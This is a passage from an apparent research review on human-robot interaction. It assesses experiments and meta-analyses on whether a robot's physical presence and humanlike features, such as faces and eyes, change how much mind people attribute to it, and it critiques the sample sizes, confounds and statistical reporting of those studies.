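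Mollahosseini and colleagues looked at an earlier step, whether people can read a robot's face. Their robot, Ryan, has a translucent, face-shaped mask with an animated face projected onto it from behind. They could therefore show the same animation on a monitor (the virtual agent), on the mask in front of the participant (the co-present robot), and in video of the mask (the on-screen robot). Participants sat at the same distance and angle in every condition, and the robot's face on video was the same size as the real one. The study also included a human for comparison. The tasks, such as judging where the eyes were looking, had right answers, so the results do not depend on how people felt about the robot.

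People judged eye gaze and certain facial expressions more accurately when the robot was in front of them than when they saw the robot or the virtual agent on a screen. Mollahosseini and colleagues found no benefit for lip-reading from a physical body or from having it in the room. This may be partly because the robot's mask does not move, and its jaw and lips are only light projected onto it. The researchers therefore warn against generalizing to other kinds of robot.

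Participants in these experiments did not rate Ryan's mind, but the finding about gaze suggests how presence could raise such ratings in other studies. If participants can see more exactly that a robot is looking at a cup, they have more reason to say that it noticed the cup. Presence would then raise the ratings by making the robot's behavior easier to read, and a better display might have the same effect.

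To test how much the display matters, Mara and colleagues had 120 visitors to an Austrian museum watch a childlike humanoid called Roboy talk with an actor for four and a half minutes, either live, in a virtual-reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The headset showed a recording of the real robot, so this report counts it as an on-screen robot, along with the two screen versions. On a 7-point scale of how close and direct the scene felt, the live version averaged 4.88, the headset 4.48, the 3D screen 3.86 and the ordinary screen 3.43. Only the two screen versions scored significantly lower than the live one.

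Ratings of Roboy's human likeness followed a different order: 3.53 live, 3.30 on the 3D screen, 3.11 on the ordinary screen and 2.91 in the headset. Only the difference between live and headset was significant. A robot can therefore look less human even when the scene feels almost as direct as a live encounter.

The difference between live and ordinary video presentations, the comparison of most interest in most studies, was 0.42 points (p = .088). Mara and colleagues think it reasonable to assume for now that live and mediated presentations do not lead to substantially different responses, but they note that they designed the study to detect only medium or larger effects. With about 30 people in each group, a true difference of 0.42 would have reached significance less than 40 percent of the time. A study would need roughly 85 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.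 The result is consistent with no effect and with one about as large as the half-point difference in the Nursebot experiment.

### Robots that run on language models

Older robots recited scripts, and experimenters could have the screen version recite the same script. A language model lets both versions hold a real conversation. Because the same model can run both, researchers can more easily claim that only the body differs, but in recent studies the body is not quite the only difference.

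The most careful of these comparisons is Kim, Lee and Mutlu's *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). Each of the 32 participants interacted with GPT-3.5 as text, as the humanoid robot Pepper, and as a voice from the same Pepper hidden behind a black screen. Using the hidden robot instead of a smart speaker kept the voice the same. Ratings of anthropomorphism, animacy and perceived intelligence did not differ significantly between the three forms.

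This is weak evidence that the body makes no difference. The ratings varied a lot, and the participants were divided among four tasks, such as haggling over a second-hand item or making up a story. The voice agent also went wrong more often than the visible robot, because people who could not see Pepper had trouble telling when it had finished speaking. And since Pepper was in the room in both conditions, the experiment tested the effect of seeing the robot, not the effect of being near it.

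The interviews in the same study are more suggestive. Four people who had to invent a story said that the robot's presence made them uncomfortable. One felt under pressure to answer at once, and another felt more embarrassed with the robot looking her in the face. Their discomfort is consistent with how the people Nursebot interviewed held back. A questionnaire about how natural or lifelike the robot seems would not measure this discomfort.

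Biswas and Murray (2026), in *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, got a very different result with the same number of participants. Their participants talked to Pepper and to a laptop, both running the same version of the Llama model, and rated Pepper higher as a social entity (p = .002). They also rated Pepper's answers as more relevant (p = .027), although the same model produced them. Perhaps liking the robot made participants think better of everything it said, in which case ratings of its mind could be inflated in the same way. The study had only two conditions, and the laptop was also physically in the room. Pepper also had a head, arms and a humanlike shape, so the result may be due more to looks and gestures than to presence.

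In Tarlan and Erdal (2024), *How Can I Assist You Today?*, ten students talked to GPT-3 through Nao, a small humanoid robot, and through Jack, a virtual human on a screen. This is the only one of these studies to report the Godspeed item on consciousness separately. Nao averaged 3.7 out of 5 and Jack 3.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only ten people. The full anthropomorphism scale also showed no significant difference, with averages of 3.22 for Nao and 3.02 for Jack.

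Apart from its size, the study has a problem that other researchers could easily repeat. In its prompt, the language model was told that it wanted people to see it as "natural, humanlike, conscious, lifelike, and elegant", which are the humanlike ends of all five pairs on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale. It was also told never to mention that it was an AI. Both agents had the same prompt, so it did not favour Nao over Jack, but it may have raised both scores and hidden a difference between them. Researchers who use a language model in such a study should keep the questionnaire's words out of the prompt and publish the prompt.

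Differences in voice can also distort the comparison. In *Botson* (2026), participants rated GPT-4o as more helpful when it was a voice alone (average 4.33) than when it spoke through a low-cost robot (2.83). They commented that the conversation flowed better without the robot, especially because the voice sounded more natural, so the averages alone don't show that a robot body makes an assistant seem less helpful. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by pairing each of two bodies, a speaker and a robot, with each of four voices that differed in how human they sounded. This design lets researchers separate the effect of the body from that of the voice.

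None of the four comparisons of a language model with and without a robot included the same robot on a video link. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the robot having a physical body from the effect of its being in the room, and the best evidence on that question still comes from scripted robots.

### Confounds and their remedies

Whether a difference between the robot and the on-screen agent counts as a confound depends on the claim. A hospital choosing between a robot and a tablet wants to know the robot's overall effect, including any effect of its size or of patients being able to touch it. A researcher who says that presence itself leads people to attribute minds has to hold other differences, such as size and touch, constant.

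Researchers often call a projected image life-size without measuring it. Powers and colleagues did measure, and found that the projected agent's head was 13 inches wide and the robot's was 8. Allowing for distance, the agent's head filled about 15 degrees of the participant's view on the large screen and 12 degrees on the monitor, against 9 or 10 degrees for the robot. Since the robot's head looked smaller, a larger head cannot explain why people found the robot more lifelike, but the mismatch makes it harder to interpret the comparison between the projected agent and the projected robot. Studies can avoid this problem by matching both the size of the image and its distance from the viewer, and should report both.

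A camera fixes one point of view, and a flat picture loses depth, which matters most for gaze and pointing. Mara and colleagues put their cameras exactly where a participant in the live condition would have sat. When gestures matter, a second view like the one in the book-moving experiment helps. Researchers should also test beforehand whether people can tell what the robot is looking at in each condition. If they can't tell on the screen, that may explain a difference in mind ratings.

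A robot in the room can turn when someone speaks, while a recording cannot, and even a live link may add a delay. One remedy is to use a two-way live link, with a camera so that the remote robot can respond to the participant, and add the same delay to the robot in the room. Another is to have no participant interact with the robot in any condition, as Mara and colleagues did by having people watch an actor interact with it. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the findings may not carry over to a robot that is talking to the participant. Researchers should also count misunderstandings and interruptions in each condition, since Kim and colleagues found that these differed.

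People can touch a robot in the room but not an agent on a screen. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) cites earlier work in which a physical body increased the sense of a social presence when people could touch the robot, but had no effect or a negative one when they couldn't. A study should either prevent all participants from touching the robot or make touch a separate condition, because letting only some of them shake its hand will at least add noise.

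Most people are used to screens but have seen few robots. In a 2017 survey cited by Mara and colleagues, 85 percent of EU citizens had never used a robot. Meeting one for the first time may be exciting enough to raise every rating and distract people from what the robot says, which would account for much of the pattern in the Nursebot study. Researchers can let participants spend some time with the robot before the experiment, much as Mara and colleagues used a neutral scene to let people get used to the headset. A better remedy is to bring participants back for several sessions and see whether the gap between room and screen shrinks. If the gap is gone by the third session, it was probably due to novelty.

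## Pooling the studies of physical presence

Most experiments that compare a robot in the room with an agent on a screen are too small to settle much on their own, and reviewers who combined them have reached different conclusions. Two older reviews favored the physical robot, while a 2025 meta-analysis found no significant difference in how humanlike people thought the two were. The disagreement comes partly from how the reviewers combined the results.

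### Counting results and averaging them

The simplest method is to compare the number of studies in which the robot scored higher with the number in which the screen version did. A meta-analysis instead averages effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Because studies use different rating scales, the effect size is often a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

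Counting how many results favor each condition gives a trivial difference the same weight as a large one. In *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), ratings of anthropomorphism averaged 12.29 for a virtual agent and 12.05 for a co-present robot, a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. Ratings of animacy averaged 13.95 for the virtual agent and 15.19 for the robot, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A strict count of directions would record one result in favor of each.

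Suppose seven studies favor the robot by 0.1 standard deviations and three favor the screen by 0.3. Most of the studies favor the robot, but if all ten are equally precise, the average favors the screen by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

Counting only significant results can lead to the opposite mistake. Studies as small as Mara and colleagues' museum experiment will usually produce nonsignificant results even when the true advantage is 0.4 standard deviations, so a reviewer who counts those results as evidence against an advantage will overlook a real one.

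The two methods may also draw on different studies. A reviewer can count a result if the paper reports which condition did better, but calculating an effect size requires averages and standard deviations, or a usable test statistic.

### Two reviews that favored the physical robot

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works and compared the direction of their effects. Robots were more persuasive and were seen more positively when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen, either as video of the same robot or as a virtual character. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But they responded no differently to a physical robot shown on a screen than to a virtual agent. Li attributed the difference to the robot's presence in the room rather than to its having a physical body.

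This is the only one of these reviews to separate the two factors, and its conclusion has lasted. In 2026, *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* still described the robotics literature as attributing the advantage to presence rather than embodiment as such. However, the evidence that presence matters is stronger than the evidence that embodiment alone doesn't. A count of studies that favors the robot in the room is some evidence of an effect, though it doesn't show how large the effect is. When a count finds no difference between two agents on a screen, there may be no effect, or the studies may have been too small to detect one.

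Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from peer-reviewed robotics venues between 2003 and 2017 to examine the "embodiment hypothesis", which holds that a physical body measurably affects how people perceive a social interaction and how well they perform in it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) reports that, in this review, people perceived agents with physical bodies more favorably than virtual ones. It adds that a physical body could also improve task performance, particularly when the robot's role was superior or subordinate to the person's.

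The hypothesis is broader than Li's conclusion, because a robot in the room that outscores an animated character supports the hypothesis whether the cause is the robot's body or its presence. The review also covered only published work, and researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison that found no difference. Both reviews covered the robotics literature from before 2015 and probably share many studies, which would make their results less independent.

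### A meta-analysis that found no significant difference

Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, averaged effect sizes from studies that compared a robot in the room with a version of it on a screen or in virtual reality. Of the records they screened, 58 came from the earlier reviews. They found 77 relevant publications, of which 12 had enough data on anthropomorphism, 12 on social presence (the sense that an artificial agent is a real social actor) and 10 on engagement. The paper's headline total of 34 studies is the sum of those three numbers, so it may count some studies more than once.

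Their effect size is r, the correlation between the version of the robot people met and the ratings they gave. The last column below gives the standardized mean difference, which is 2r/√(1 - r²) for two groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Studies (participants) | r (95% interval) | Interval in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism, all | 11 (642) | -0.015 (-0.178 to 0.151) | -0.36 to 0.31 |
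| Screens only | 7 (501) | -0.07 (-0.231 to 0.084) | -0.47 to 0.17 |
| Virtual reality only | 6 (326) | -0.025 (-0.381 to 0.339) | -0.82 to 0.72 |
| Social presence, all | 9 (376) | -0.12 (-0.41 to 0.16) | -0.90 to 0.32 |
| Screens only | 7 (302) | -0.25 (-0.57 to 0.04) | -1.39 to 0.08 |
| Virtual reality only | 4 (259) | -0.001 (-0.45 to 0.45) | -1.01 to 1.01 |
| Engagement, all | 9 (402) | -0.19 (-0.41 to 0.04) | -0.90 to 0.08 |

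The paper doesn't state whether a negative number favors the robot in the room or the other version. The table rows are labeled "Non-physical", which suggests that r measures the effect of replacing the physical robot. If so, negative numbers favor the robot in the room. Readers who need to rely on the direction can check this inference against the researchers' posted data and code.

On that reading, all seven averages in the table favor the physical robot, although the rows overlap and some of the differences are tiny. The interval for anthropomorphism would range from an average disadvantage of 0.31 standard deviations for the physical robot to an advantage of 0.36. If the sign runs the other way, the range would be from a disadvantage of 0.36 to an advantage of 0.31.

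An advantage of 0.36 would be worth knowing about. In Mara and colleagues' museum study, live and ordinary video presentations of Roboy differed by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. This difference is slightly outside the interval for all the anthropomorphism studies but inside the one for screens, which is the more relevant comparison. Esterwood and colleagues suggest that screens may have an effect too small for seven studies to detect.

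These figures are corrected for unreliable scales. Random error in a questionnaire makes any real relationship look weaker than it is, and the correction is meant to offset this. The difference in people's raw ratings would be slightly smaller.

#### Why this does not show equivalence

Esterwood and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that non-physical versions are "viable alternatives" to robots in the room. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and here they are also compatible with differences that many researchers would care about.

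To show equivalence, researchers decide how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. If the smallest difference that matters is half a standard deviation, the overall result for anthropomorphism passes, because its whole interval lies between -0.5 and 0.5, but it fails if the threshold is 0.2. The interval for social presence is too wide to pass even at half a standard deviation.

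The interval also applies only to the average effect, and the studies differed considerably. For anthropomorphism, I², the estimated share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance, was 64 percent. The paper gives the variance of the correlations as 0.049. If 64 percent of that variance reflects real differences between studies, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.18 on the r scale. If they are also normally distributed, roughly one study in six would have a true effect of at least 0.4 standard deviations in the direction that probably favors the physical robot, and about as many would have one of at least 0.3 in the other direction. Presence could therefore make a clear difference in some settings even if the average effect were exactly zero.

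Esterwood and colleagues tested whether the choice of screen or virtual reality explained the variation and found no sign that it did, but with so few studies they could have missed a difference. The effect of presence may also depend on the task. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments* argues that a robot within a person's reach helps the robot and person attend to the same thing and refer to places around them. Presence might then matter more when they sort objects on a table than when they discuss flossing.

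Like many of the original experiments, the pooled comparison does not separate the effect of having a body from the effect of being in the room, because "non-physical" covers both videos of real robots and computer-generated robots. A null result does not contradict Li's claim that presence matters and a body alone does not, since there could still be a real effect of presence if both kinds of comparison went into the average.

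#### Outliers and misprints

Esterwood and colleagues removed studies whose results were far from the rest, including the 2007 Nursebot experiment, in which people found the robots more lifelike than the agents. They also dropped the 2008 Nursebot paper from the analysis of social presence. They report that putting the outliers back made no significant difference. But an extreme result may be informative when studies vary for real reasons, so the results are worth reading both with and without the outliers.

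The paper's heterogeneity statistics contain several apparent misprints. For anthropomorphism, the text gives p = .002 but the table gives p = .11. The text is right, because Q, a measure of the total disagreement between studies, is 28.11 with 10 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about .002. The .11 belongs to the screen studies, for which the table wrongly prints .49. A reader who saw only the table might think the anthropomorphism results were consistent.

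For social presence, the text gives Q = 3.87 with 8 degrees of freedom and I² = 79 percent, but these values cannot both be right. I² is Q minus the degrees of freedom, divided by Q, and is set to zero when Q is smaller than the degrees of freedom. A Q of 38.7 would give 79 percent, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The same mistake would explain the engagement result, where the printed Q is 3.2 and a Q of 32 would give the stated 75 percent. Neither discrepancy changes the averages, but they are a reason to recalculate the averages from the posted data before relying on them.

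### A meta-analysis that favored the robot in the room

Averaging effect sizes across studies sometimes does show an effect. Liang and Nejat (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*, pooled 14 studies in which people interacted with a physical robot either in the room or on a screen. They excluded virtual agents, so their comparison better isolates the effect of presence. Positive effect sizes favor the robot in the room.

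Across all outcomes, the advantage of physical presence was 0.76 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.37 to 1.15. It was 0.65 (0.10 to 1.20) for perceptions and attitudes, the category most relevant to mind attribution, and 0.80 (0.37 to 1.24) for the category labeled efficacy. The result for enjoyment and other positive experiences was too imprecise to be useful, with an interval from -1.41 to 5.31.

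There are good reasons to distrust the size of these effects. Liang and Nejat found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects (Egger's test, p = .002), which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. They downgraded their own evidence for this reason. The studies behind the overall result also disagreed greatly (I² = 97.4 percent), so the method gave them fairly similar weights whatever their size. An experiment with 7,685 people in a shopping mall counted for only slightly more than one with 44.

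The categories are also broad. Perceptions and attitudes include trust, likeability, human-like features and ease of use, while efficacy combines people's task performance and workload with the robot's social presence. The mall experiment, for instance, measured whether shoppers greeted a robot called RoboThespian, chatted with it and did what it asked. An average over such different outcomes cannot show whether people thought the robot more capable of feeling or planning.

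The results of the two meta-analyses conflict less than their conclusions do. If negative numbers in Esterwood and colleagues' tables favor the physical robot, their interval for anthropomorphism includes an average advantage of up to 0.36 standard deviations. Liang and Nejat's interval for perceptions and attitudes starts at 0.10. An advantage of 0.2 or 0.3 fits both intervals and seems more likely than no advantage or one as large as 0.65, though the two papers did not average the same outcomes.

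A study that compares separate groups needs about 175 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The anthropomorphism studies in the 2025 analysis averaged 63 participants per study.

### Acceptance and objective outcomes

*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* (2025), a preprint, reviews 30 studies with 1,944 participants to test whether people are more accepting of a robot when it is in the room. The pooled effect, from 25 of the results, was 0.07, with an interval from -0.02 to 0.16. The abstract labels this number r², but it must be r because the interval includes negative values and a square cannot be negative. In standard deviations, the interval runs from about -0.04 to 0.32.

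The abstract does not state which version a positive number favors. Either way, the average effect on acceptance is probably small, and the preprint establishes this more firmly than Esterwood and colleagues establish it for anthropomorphism. The results again varied more between studies than chance would explain, and neither the type of display nor the field of application accounted for the variation. Acceptance here includes trust, anxiety, enjoyment and intention to use the robot. It can even fall when people attribute more of a mind to a robot, since they might refuse to have it at home because it seems too aware of them.

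Questionnaires may also miss effects on people's behavior. Esterwood and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023), found better outcomes with physically embodied robots than with depicted ones on objective measures, but not on subjective ones. The meta-analysis was about the effectiveness of anthropomorphic design, so its result bears most directly on whether humanlike features work better on a real robot than in a picture or video, and is only indirect evidence about presence itself.

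Esterwood and colleagues say their results contradict this finding, because they saw no significant difference in objectively measured engagement, such as where people looked or how long they stayed. But that result came from only five studies, and its interval, from -0.61 to 0.26 on the r scale, includes a very large advantage for the physical robot. The result is therefore too imprecise to contradict the earlier finding.

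### The missing estimate for mind attribution

None of these analyses pools results on mind attribution, and a search found no other analysis that does. Koban and Banks combined six studies but did not use them to compare a robot in the room with one on a screen.

Anthropomorphism is a poor substitute for mind attribution. Five of the studies that Esterwood and colleagues pooled used subscales or adaptations of Godspeed, whose anthropomorphism items barely touch on having a mind. Presence could raise people's ratings of what a robot notices and intends without making its face look any less artificial. Social presence is arguably closer to mind attribution, since a real social actor has intentions. In comparisons with screens, the average effect on social presence was -0.25, or about half a standard deviation, probably in the physical robot's favor. The interval includes zero, but that doesn't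 justify assuming that presence has no effect on mind attribution.

A little direct evidence comes from *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), which measured mind perception in two online experiments with videos of robots and a third with a physical robot. A comparison across the experiments suggested that ratings were higher when the robot was physically present. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, and they call for a more rigorous follow-up. People who answer an online survey may also differ from people who come to meet a robot, so the gap might not be due to presence.

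A useful meta-analysis would need studies that compare the same robot in the room and on video and report averages and standard deviations for agency and experience separately. It should analyze virtual agents separately and state whether a positive number favors the robot in the room or the one on video. Experimenters can make this analysis possible by publishing their ratings item by item, even when their study is too small to detect an effect.

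## Testing the effect of humanlike looks

A robot looks much the same over a video link as it does in person, so experiments on presence don't show how much its looks matter. To test that, researchers have to change how a robot looks without changing what it does. They have three ways of doing this, but each tends to change something else as well.

Morphing gives the finest control over how humanlike a robot looks. Software blends a picture of a machine with a picture of a person to make a series of faces running from one to the other. The pictures are still, so behavior can't vary between them. But participants may rely on looks more than they would with a robot that talks and moves, because they have nothing else to judge.

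An experimenter can test the effect of humanlike looks by changing one part of a robot and keeping the rest the same, for example by putting a different face on its screen or erasing the eyes from a photograph. But body parts also suggest abilities, so people might see more of a mind in a robot with eyes either because it looks more human or because it looks able to see.

Researchers can also compare two existing robots that people might meet in real life. The two will usually differ in size, material and movement as well as in how human they look, and researchers cannot separate the effects of these differences if they test only one robot of each kind.

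### Morphing a machine into a person

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, used morphing to find out how human a face has to look before people credit it with a mind. They started with three pictures: EDDIE, a robot head with exposed wiring; a humanoid head with an oval shell; and a person. They blended EDDIE into the humanoid in steps of 10 percent, and then the humanoid into the person in the same way. They had 160 people rate every picture online from 1 to 7 on five questions.

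Ratings barely moved between EDDIE and the humanoid. They began to climb only when the pictures contained some of the human face, at around 25 percent human. Martini and colleagues describe this with two straight lines:

- rating = a + bx, if x is less than d
- rating = e + cx, otherwise

Here x is the picture's position in the series, and d is the breakpoint where the first line ends and the second begins. The slopes b and c are the gains per step before and after d, a is the starting level, and e sets the height of the second line.

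| Question | Start (a) | Gain per step before the break (b) | Gain per step after it (c) | Breakpoint (d), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks alive | 2.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 11.9 (11.0 to 12.8) |
| Looks like it has a mind | 2.15 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 12.8 (12.0 to 13.7) |
| Would be an interesting conversationalist | 2.42 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 12.8 (11.9 to 13.6) |
| Likes to hang out with friends | 1.94 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 13.8 (12.9 to 14.6) |
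| Would feel pain after a fall | 1.61 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 14.7 (14.0 to 15.5) |

The ten steps from EDDIE to the humanoid together added about 0.3 points to the rating for having a mind, while a single step after the breakpoint added 0.44. If this pattern holds for whole robots, a humanlike outline would add almost nothing to the rating of a humanoid that still looks like a machine, and looks alone would not make much difference until the robot had distinctly human features.

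Martini and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether something could have a mind at all, and only then consider particular states such as pain. Their evidence is that the breakpoint fell in the same place for every question, but their figures for the first experiment contradict this. They count an estimate as different from the rest if its interval excludes the average of all five, 13.2. The intervals for "looks alive" and "would feel pain" both exclude that average, and they do not overlap. People apparently needed a face to be nearly three steps more human to say it would feel pain than to say it looked alive.

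A second experiment supports the idea better. In it, 158 people answered 39 questions about each of 11 pictures, and the breakpoints for all eight groups of questions fell between the faces that were 40 and 60 percent human. It also gives better evidence that there is a break at all. The researchers compared their models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra complexity, where lower is better. In the first experiment, the AIC was 73.8 for the two lines and 74.1 for a smooth curve, practically a tie. In the second, it was 74.3 for the two lines and 142.0 for the curve. However, each participant made 429 ratings for 50 cents, so some of the answers were probably careless.

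The breakpoint moved from about 25 to about 50 percent human between the experiments, so neither number should be used as a design target. Martini and colleagues think that more specific questions, or fewer pictures to compare, may have made people stricter. They also acknowledge that the break may come from joining two series made from three pictures, rather than from a real divide between things with and without minds.

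The percentages also describe how the software blended the faces, not how human they looked. If the shell barely made EDDIE look more human, flat mind ratings are unsurprising. Researchers repeating the study should have a separate group rate how human each face looks and plot the mind ratings against those scores.

### Changing one robot's face

With a real robot, participants can judge looks alongside behavior. *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) used a wheeled robot that came into the room, took the participant's blood pressure and left. Each of the 30 participants went through this three times, with the robot's screen showing a humanlike face, a silver face or just the words "healthcare robot".

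Participants then rated the robot's agency and experience. Both faces raised both ratings compared with the screen with no face. The humanlike face did not get significantly higher ratings than the silver one for agency (p = .259) or experience (p = .072), even though people found it more humanlike (49 against 39 on a 100-point scale, p = .020). According to the paper's subtitle, a more humanlike face leads people to perceive more mind, but the tests show only that having a face does.

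The comparison with no face also changes more than looks, because the faces moved their lips as the robot spoke, while the version without a face showed a line of text. The two faces had the same animation, so comparing them isolates looks better, but that comparison was inconclusive and could have missed a real effect. With thirty people seeing both versions, the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation is about 80 percent, and lower after the correction for multiple comparisons that Broadbent and colleagues applied.

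The researchers told participants that the study was about which robot people preferred, then showed everyone all three screens. Participants could easily have worked out what the researchers were varying. Showing each person only one screen would avoid this but would require a much larger sample.

The silver face had metallic skin as well as blank holes for eyes, so even this comparison mixed two features. Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster (2026), in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots*, varied only the eyes. They used AI to generate realistic pictures of humanoids and made a version of each with the eyes removed. According to Dolan's *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (2026), 200 adults in the first experiment each rated 24 pictures from 1 to 9 on four questions, such as whether the robot could experience fear.

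Robots with eyes got higher ratings for both agency and experience, and the gap was wider for childlike robots than for adult-looking ones. According to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025), the effect appeared whether the eyes were on a screen or built into the face. The pictures showed many different robots, so the result is unlikely to depend on the oddities of one machine, an advantage over most studies of looks. But neither account gives an effect size, so it is hard to tell how much eyes matter compared with other design choices.

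In the second experiment, 100 other people took an implicit association test, in which they sorted pictures and words as fast as they could. People tend to sort faster when pictures and words they associate with each other share a response. Participants associated robots with eyes with words like "autonomous" and "emotional", and robots without eyes with words like "mindless" and "unfeeling". This shows that they associated eyes with feeling, but not that they believed a particular robot could feel. It also doesn't establish that eyes affect mind perception at a preconscious level, as the university's press release concludes, because participants could see the pictures clearly. Erasing the eyes may also have made the faces look damaged, which could have affected the results.

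Humanlike eyes may matter more than humanlike arms and legs when people attribute minds. In *Human nature in a virtual world* (2025), 213 people made 417 avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual worlds, and rated them for agency and experience. Researchers then coded how human each avatar's anatomy was. Human sensory features, such as eyes and skin, were more strongly associated with both ratings than human limbs were. But the same people designed and rated the avatars, so the features may not have caused the ratings. Someone who wanted an expressive character, for example, may have given it large eyes and then rated it as expressive. The result also may not apply to robots, because avatars represent people, which robots normally don't.

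These results, together with the range over which Martini and colleagues' ratings stayed flat, suggest that "human likeness" is too coarse a variable. An oval shell and a pair of eyes both make a robot look more human, but only the eyes clearly raised mind ratings. A study that reports only that one robot was "more humanlike" than another doesn't tell designers or replicators which features differed, which is the information they need most.

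### Comparing different robots

In *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), 20 men played a game against four opponents: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a robot called BARTHOC Jr. that looked like a five-year-old child from the waist up, and a man. The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Normally, each player is better off defecting, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Under the points that Krach and colleagues list, however, cooperating never scored less than defecting, so the temptation to defect came from an instruction to beat the opponent as well as to score highly.

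All four opponents played at random, but the participants did not know this. The participants met the opponents face to face and then played them from inside a brain scanner, where a picture showed which opponent they were playing. Two brain regions that are active when people think about other minds, the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex, became steadily more active from the laptop to the Lego arms, to BARTHOC Jr., to the man. Ratings of the opponents' intelligence rose in the same order.

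Krach and colleagues attribute the differences in ratings to looks, since the play was matched. But body and looks changed together. The Lego arms gave the computer a body of sorts, and BARTHOC Jr. added a torso, hands and a face. Movement also differed, because BARTHOC Jr. turned toward whoever was playing at the first meeting, while the Lego arms only pressed their buttons. The man at the top of the scale was also the only one of the four with a mind. A trend across all four can be significant even if the two robots hardly differ, so it cannot show how much higher ratings are for a humanlike robot than for a mechanical one.

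The scanner also complicates the test, because participants saw the opponent only in a brief picture during the games, so the main difference was whom they believed they were playing. The review *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* makes the point that, in such games generally, the belief about the partner explains the differences in brain activity, rather than the partner itself.

*A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2020) compared two robots using only pictures. Children aged 5, 7 and 9 answered 25 yes-or-no questions about a person and one of the robots. Half of the 144 children in the analysis saw NAO, a small humanoid with legs and three-fingered hands. The other half saw Robovie, which has wheels, arms without hands and a more abstract head. The questions covered perception, emotion, desires and intentions, imagination, and knowledge, with a score out of 5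 for each.

The children attributed more mental states to NAO than to Robovie. The published averages are 3.98 and 3.4, but these seem to include the children's answers about the person. Across both groups, the robots averaged 2.7 and the person 4.6, and the midpoint of those two scores is close to the midpoint of the published averages. If the two groups rated the person alike, the gap between the robots was roughly 1.1 points, about twice the published gap.

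Looks mattered more to the older children. Five-year-olds attributed more mental states to the robots overall, but they rated NAO and Robovie differently only on perception and knowledge. By age 9, children's ratings of the two robots differed on every measure except imagination. Manzi and colleagues link the younger children's higher ratings to animism, a tendency to treat objects as alive that fades during childhood.

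The experiment compares only two robots, so in one sense it has a sample of one at each level of human likeness, however many children take part. NAO may have done better because it looks more human, or because it looks more like a toy. Researchers could fix this by using several robots at each level and treating both robots and participants as sources of random variation in the analysis.

Pooling many studies helps with this problem, but it mixes different kinds of design. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized benefit of humanlike design overall, but no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance. Humanlike design can include a robot's voice and movements as well as its looks, and most outcomes were general perceptions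 of the robot. The analysis makes it likely that humanlike features have some effect, but it does not estimate how much looks contribute to mind attribution.

### Are raters only reporting resemblance?

A participant asked whether an 80 percent human face would feel pain might just report that it looks a lot like a person. Her pain rating would then be a second measure of human likeness. Martini and colleagues may have encouraged this by asking how the face "looks" in two of their five questions.

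If a participant reasons that a robot looks human and so probably feels pain, she has attributed a mind to it, even if her reason is a poor one. Her rating is misleading only if she is reporting that the robot looks human and draws no conclusion from it.

In Martini and colleagues' second experiment, the fully mechanical face started at 2.71 for cognitive skills and 1.61 for emotions. If participants had judged only how closely the faces resembled a human's, the two ratings should have moved together, so participants must also have brought some idea of what machines can do. Emotion ratings rose more steeply after the breakpoint (1.89 points per step, against 1.39 for cognitive skills), but this is no further evidence. On the fitted lines both ratings end at about 6.7 for the human face, so the emotion ratings had to rise faster because they started lower.

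In Broadbent and colleagues' data, people who found the robot more humanlike also credited it with more experience when its screen showed the humanlike face, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was only 0.13 with the silver face, so people were not simply making the same judgment twice. With only thirty participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the true correlation for the silver face could be close to 0.5.

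The objection is easier to rule out for the avatars. The people who made them rated robot avatars as highly as human ones for agency, and animal and fantasy avatars about as highly as human ones for experience. Resemblance to a human cannot explain that pattern. In Manzi and colleagues' study, five-year-olds were less willing than older children to say that NAO could feel negative emotions such as anger, sadness and fear. They seem to have thought of NAO as a friendly playmate, not just as something that looked more or less human.

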